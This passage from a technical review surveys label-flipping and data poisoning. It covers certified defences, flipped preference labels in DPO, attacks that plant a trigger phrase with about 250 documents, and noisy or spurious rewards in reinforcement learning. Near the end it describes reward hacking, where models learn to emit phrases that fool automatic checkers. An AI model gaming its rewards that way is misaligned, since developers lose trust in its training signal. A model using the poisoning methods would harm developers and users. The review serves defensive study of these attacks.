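A simple count helps to explain why splitting the data can weaken the defence. Suppose 1,000 identical points all have the correct label and a model predicts the majority label. An attacker needs 501 flips to change the prediction of one model trained on all the points. If the defender instead trains ten models on 100 points each and takes a majority vote, the attacker needs only 306 flips, 51 in each of six parts. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a similar difference on the handwritten 1s and 7s, where a single kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy of about 80% at the number of flips that reduced the best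 split version's to zero.

These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and are approximations for any real network. With high probability, a network whose narrowest layer has w units differs from the kernel method by at most about ln w/√w times an unknown constant. Widening that layer from 1,000 units to 100,000 reduces this bound by a factor of only six.

For ordinary networks, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* instead tracks the range of values that each parameter could take under any allowed attack. The ranges widen at every training step, and according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues they can become too wide to guarantee anything after a few steps, especially with many classes. Even for a single linear layer trained for two epochs on CIFAR-10 features, this method certified much less than ScaLabelCert did for a comparable wide network.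 Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used the method to count the label flips needed to change each model in a vote. This raised the vote's certified accuracy substantially, but it took so much computation that they could split the data into only a few parts.

### Graphs with few labels

Partitioning works poorly when there are few labels to divide, as is common for graph neural networks. These networks classify items, such as scientific papers linked by citations, partly by their connections. Cora-ML, a standard citation data set, has 2,810 papers on seven topics. Gosch and colleagues used 843 of their labels for training. With 80 parts, each model had about ten labels, and the models' vote was about 40% accurate. A single network trained on all the training labels reached 78.8%.

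They added estimated labels within each part. They first spread the original labels along citations to nearby papers and added the most confident guesses, up to 50 for each topic, to the training set. They then trained a network on this larger set, added its most confident predictions, and trained a final network on the result. Each part uses only its own original labels, so one flip still changes at most one vote. The added labels restored accuracy to between 70% and 80% on most of the data sets they tested. With 80 parts, the vote can certify robustness to at most 40 flips, which is 4.7% of the Cora-ML training labels.

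Gosch and colleagues compared their method with LabelCert on a two-class version of Cora-ML. With 5% of labels flipped, certified accuracy averaged 66.5% for their method and 68.7% for LabelCert, but the result for their method had a standard deviation of 17.8 points across runs. With 10% flipped, the averages were 36.2% for their method and 32.6% for LabelCert. LabelCert can handle only about 20 to 40 labels in this setting, so 5% means one or two flips.

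They also certified votes against attackers who add or delete citations, by dividing the citations among the models. Such a certificate is useful only if it guarantees higher accuracy than a network that ignores citations, since these attacks cannot affect that network. On Cora-ML, such a network was 74.0% accurate. Plain partitioning did worse even without an attack, but the vote did better once each model had added likely links between papers it placed in the same class.

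Both techniques assume that connected items usually belong to the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, they began to help when about 60% of connections joined items of the same class, and they worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, a related citation data set, the figure is 81%.

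## Flipped preferences and wrong rewards in language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on preference labels. Unlike the labels in the preceding sections, which name a class or a value, a preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a judge considered better. Flipping the label swaps the winner and the loser. For mathematics and code, developers often use automatic checkers instead, which give a response a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A mistaken reward acts much like a wrong label.

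### How preference labels train a model

Most methods start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y). The probability that a judge prefers y to z is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)),

where σ is the same function as in logistic regression. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of a token. They then train the main model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is the main model as it was before this stage.

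Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the reward model and uses the language model's own probabilities as scores. If π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model, the loss on a comparison is −log σ(m), where

m = β [log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))].

This is the logistic loss with a new kind of margin, m. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. Then m is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the model assigns the recorded label a probability of 53%. Flipping the label reverses the sign of m.

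Some wrong preference labels are honest mistakes, which are more likely when responses are long or hard to follow, but others may be deliberate. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) argue that the most realistic attacker is a malicious annotator, who can choose the labels but cannot change the prompts or responses.

### How much flipped preferences hurt

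Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, measured the damage from flipped labels on two public data sets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH_Golden. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, with standard DPO after flipping up to 40% of the labels. In the table, accuracy is the share of correctly labelled test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly. The win rate is how often another language model judged the trained model's responses better than those from before preference training. Ties count as half, so 50% means no improvement.

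| Labels flipped | HH_Golden, accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

A model's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses does not reliably indicate the quality of its own responses, or vice versa. With 10% of the HH_Golden labels flipped, the model still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, but its own responses were worse than before preference training. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, the model ranked pairs little better than chance, yet its responses still won 64% of comparisons.

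Unlike symmetric noise, these flips depended on features of each pair, such as the lengths of the responses. Xu and colleagues computed a flip probability from those features and flipped every pair that scored above 0.8. The flipped pairs therefore resembled one another, so wrong labels could form a majority among similar pairs, as they did in the thousand-point example. A model that learned all the flips would rank 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of pairs correctly at the four flip rates, which is close to the accuracy on HH_Golden. Random mistakes at the same rates would probably do less harm, but the harm can still be large. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which raising the flip rate by 10 percentage points could lower the win rate by 30 points.

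### What an attacker's flips must add up to

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues analysed deliberately chosen label flips in log-linear DPO, a simplified version in which each response has a fixed list of features and training adjusts only their weights. As in logistic regression, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a constant vector. Here that vector is βv, where v is the winner's features minus the loser's.

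Suppose an attacker wants training to end at particular target weights. Training stops where the gradient of the total loss is zero. If g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target, the attacker's flips must contribute exactly −g. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no response's feature vector is longer than 1. The difference between two responses is then at most 2, and one flip contributes at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

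‖g‖/(2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. For example, if β is 0.1 and the average gradient over 100,000 comparisons has a length of 0.01 at the target, then ‖g‖ is 1,000 and the attack takes at least 5,000 flips, or 5% of the labels. With a million similar comparisons, the minimum is 50,000. For a given target, the bound is therefore roughly a fixed share of the data.

Meeting this minimum does not guarantee success, because the attacker can use only the comparisons already in the data. If no comparison pairs a response that recommends a certain product with one that doesn't, flipping labels cannot directly change the weight on that feature. Deciding whether any set of flips reaches the target is NP-hard in general, so the best attack is hard to find, though good approximations may still be possible. In experiments on the Stanford Human Preferences data set, success depended on how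 the available shifts were arranged.

The constant shift also holds for a reward model that is linear in fixed features, but the minimum above does not apply to a neural network that learns its own features.

Kusaka and colleagues studied how few labels an attacker could flip to produce a given change in a linear reward model. The labels affect such a model only through one total for each feature, so two sets of flips that change these totals equally produce the same model. With a single feature, flipping 100 labels on pairs that differ by 0.1 has the same effect as flipping 10 labels on pairs that differ by 1. More comparisons per feature allow more substitutions of this kind. In their experiments, attacks needed far fewer flips when there were few features relative to the number of comparisons.

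They also derived lower and upper limits on the minimum cost. The lower limit uses only the part of an attack's label changes that affects the reward model, written as one number d for each comparison. If the cost counts flips, it is at least the sum of the squared d values divided by the largest d. For example, if 1,000 comparisons each have d = 0.1, the limit is 10/0.1, or 100 flips.

Unlike Yang and colleagues, Kusaka and colleagues could compute the minimum efficiently, because they let labels change by fractions, as if many annotators had judged each pair. With one label per pair, an attacker has to round the solution and may then miss the target. The guarantee also assumes the attacker can see the whole data set and the reward model's features stay fixed. Within those limits, it implies that a developer cannot judge the risk from an untrusted annotator by the number of flips in a known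 attack, since a smaller set may have the same effect.

The number of planted documents an attack needs may hardly grow with the size of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Fine-tuning experiments showed a similar pattern. The study planted documents and did not flip labels, so it does not establish how many flipped labels an attack would need.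 However, its results show that describing an attack's size as a fraction of the data can be misleading. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. When clean text does not contain the trigger, the attacker also has no correct examples to outnumber, unlike an attacker trying to change a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts.

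### Losses that allow for flips

The simplest defences are smoothed DPO (cDPO), which applies label smoothing to preference labels, and corrected DPO (rDPO), which applies loss correction to them. Both set their weights using an assumed flip rate ε. The rDPO correction is exact on average only if every label flips with the same known probability.

Xu and colleagues allow the flip probability to differ between pairs. If p is the model's probability for the true preference and ε is the flip probability for that pair, the recorded label has probability

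(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Their loss, the negative logarithm of this quantity, is a version of forward correction with a separate flip rate for each pair. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the recorded winner when the model already gives that winner probability p. A negative value means a push towards the loser.

| Loss | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
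| Smoothed, ε = 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Corrected, ε = 0.2 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Input-dependent, ε = 0.2 for this pair | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Input-dependent, ε = 0.8 for this pair | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.21 |

Standard and corrected DPO update the model most when it strongly favours the response labelled as worse, which is when the label is most likely to be wrong. The input-dependent loss makes a much smaller update in that case, and if the label has probably been flipped, this loss trains the model towards the opposite preference.

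Xu and colleagues proved that their loss has the same minimum as the loss on clean labels, given unlimited data and the correct flip probability for every pair. In practice they estimate these probabilities with a small logistic model, which they train in alternation with the language model. The labels alone are not enough to estimate the probabilities, because a group of flipped pairs looks the same as a group of pairs on which people have the opposite preference. The method relies on the language model learning widespread patterns before it fits the errors, so it starts by training the logistic model for a period. With 20% of the HH_Golden labels flipped, skipping this step lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0% in otherwise identical runs.

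The next table compares the losses under the same kind of simulated flips. Each cell gives accuracy, then win rate. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are larger open models.

| Model and data | Labels flipped | Standard DPO | Smoothed | Corrected | Input-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 20% | 83.5%, 30.0% | 82.5%, 62.3% | 87.8%, 53.6% | 98.1%, 82.9% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6%, 26.9% | 60.9%, 49.1% | 56.8%, 54.1% | 98.8%, 78.6% |
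| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 73.9%, 62.9% | 75.2%, 64.5% | 74.0%, 59.8% | 78.8%, 65.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0%, 56.1% | 65.7%, 56.1% | 64.0%, 55.9% | 78.9%, 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 71.4%, 45.8% | 73.0%, 47.8% | 72.0%, 44.8% | 78.1%, 61.4% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1%, 35.4% | 63.2%, 34.6% | 63.1%, 36.7% | 78.5%, 59.0% |

Smoothing and correction barely improved the ranking of pairs in most cases, though both greatly improved Pythia's responses on HH_Golden. The input-dependent loss did best throughout, but the test favoured it, because the simulated flips followed a logistic function of features such as length and the defence estimated a logistic function of length. The test also deliberately violated the uniform flip rate that smoothing and correction assume. An attacker would have no reason to flip labels uniformly or according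 to a logistic function of such features.

### Removing the pairs that matter most

Yang and colleagues proposed a defence in October 2026 that makes no assumption about which labels an attacker flips. Flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by the same amount whether or not the label has already been flipped, so the defender can calculate the size of the shift from the data before training. If the defender expects at most K flips, hard trimming removes the K pairs with the largest shifts. Soft trimming keeps those pairs but gives them less weight the larger their shifts are.

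Let N be the number of pairs and δ the largest shift among those that remain after hard trimming. For any set of up to K flips, the average gradient then differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

B + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term, B, is the error that the defence introduces by discarding information. The second limits the effect of any flips that remain. If the loss has curvature of at least μ in every direction that training uses, the total divided by μ bounds the distance between the trained weights and those of clean DPO. The guarantee covers log-linear models that are trained by full-batch gradient descent and stay within a bounded region. It fails if the attacker makes more than K flips. It limits the average change in the model but, unlike a partition certificate, does not certify any single response.

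The bound does not prove that trimming beats standard DPO. Yang and colleagues' formula for the largest possible B never gives a value below the worst gradient shift that K flips could cause with no defence, because removing a pair can change the gradient by almost as much as flipping it. Trimming helps when the removed pairs would have affected training in much the same way as the remaining pairs, so that the actual B is small.

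They tested the defence on 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model trained on clean labels, so lower is better. In one attack, the flips fell on exactly the pairs with the largest shifts. Hard trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and soft trimming reduced it to 0.064. This was the best case for hard trimming, because K matched the number of flips and the method removed every wrong label.

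The improvement was much smaller against an attack that aimed for a particular target. DPO with a penalty on moving away from the reference weights had a divergence of 0.130, which fell to 0.118 with hard trimming and 0.123 with soft trimming. Across three data sets, both combinations did better than standard DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were wrong, but with fewer flips the defence could do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues call the 30% setting a severe stress test rather than an estimate of how common such attacks are. Their main experiments used a linear model on ready-made text features, so the results do not show how well trimming would protect a full language model.

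### Random rewards that improved mathematics

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several responses to each problem and a checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and the others less likely. If a coin toss decides each reward instead, the model should learn nothing about mathematics, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to receive a 1.

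In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training with wrong rewards could still raise test scores. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
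| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from a change in style towards writing code. Before RLVR, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code, although it could not run any. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without code. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin each response with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

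Random and other uninformative rewards did little to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data cutoff, flawed rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better. Shao and colleagues advise researchers to test training methods on several model families.

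### Clipping, memorised tests and the starting model

The first version of the paper did not establish the exact mechanism. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.012. Random rewards average out to zero after GRPO subtracts the group's mean, but clipping makes the average update non-zero and favours responses that are already likely. In their experiments, runs with clipping improved steadily, while runs without it did not, though some improved or declined by chance.

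Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, instead blame contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's results fell to 0% and 2%. Random rewards might therefore help Qwen retrieve answers that were in its training data.

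To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They also found that the original model did better on MATH-500 without its official chat format, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to that format.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculate that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than that of the ordinary update. This comparison isn't decisive, because large random updates can cancel out over time while a small, consistent contribution adds up. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence, since accuracy often rose in them and could fall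 when clipping was used.

Chen and colleagues also saw gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's responses rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before training broke down. A smaller Qwen model with possible contamination gained much less, so contamination doesn't seem to be enough for large gains. But it may still be necessary, because both the original Llama model and its teacher showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

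Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from misdirected rewards. Suppose c of G responses are correct. Random rewards then remove an average of c(G − c)/G from the total signal that correct responses should receive. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if half are right but 1.75 if 14 are right, or if only two are. In every case the loss equals the whole intended signal, so correct responses receive no net encouragement on average. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

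Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, showed that the starting model matters even when the responses and rewards are the same. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one after a little more training on more carefully selected data. They trained both on the same stored responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. With responses from the earlier version, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs and the later version gained 4.5. With responses from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Because the problems were generated, test contamination is unlikely to explain the gains.

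Results varied widely between runs. One run raised the later version from 13.5% to 80.0% using responses from the earlier one, although the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points. Random rewards can therefore produce a much better model by luck, but a developer needs correct answers to identify it.

The prompt also affects how much random rewards help. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Random rewards then raised the accuracy of a later checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The training prompts contained no questions to learn from, so training must have made better use of abilities the model already had.

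### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones at random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − a − b.

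When both shares equal a flip rate q, J is 1 − 2q. Random flips shrink the gap between good and bad rules by the same factor in Angluin and Laird's model. A theoretical analysis in one of the studies predicts slower learning if J is positive, no consistent progress if it is zero, and collapse if it is negative. Rewarding answers by coin toss gives J = 0, so the gains from random rewards show that a model's existing habits can produce improvement that this analysis does not predict.

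The prediction holds fairly well in other cases. After training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is still 0.4. Flipping rewards for individual responses did more damage than flipping them for a whole group. In one study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of groups lowered them by less than 2 points.

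Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In one experiment, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, the checker was a language model that certain opening phrases could fool, and by the end of training 94% of responses consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". Unlike flipped labels in a fixed data set, such errors can start out rare and become common as the model learns to trigger them, so a low initial error rate offers little reassurance.

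In language models too, correcting for a known error rate works best when the errors are random. It failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even when researchers supplied the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no single method that had worked against random errors, consistent errors and errors that a model could exploit. They also consider it unresolved what causes the gains from random rewards, and warn that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.
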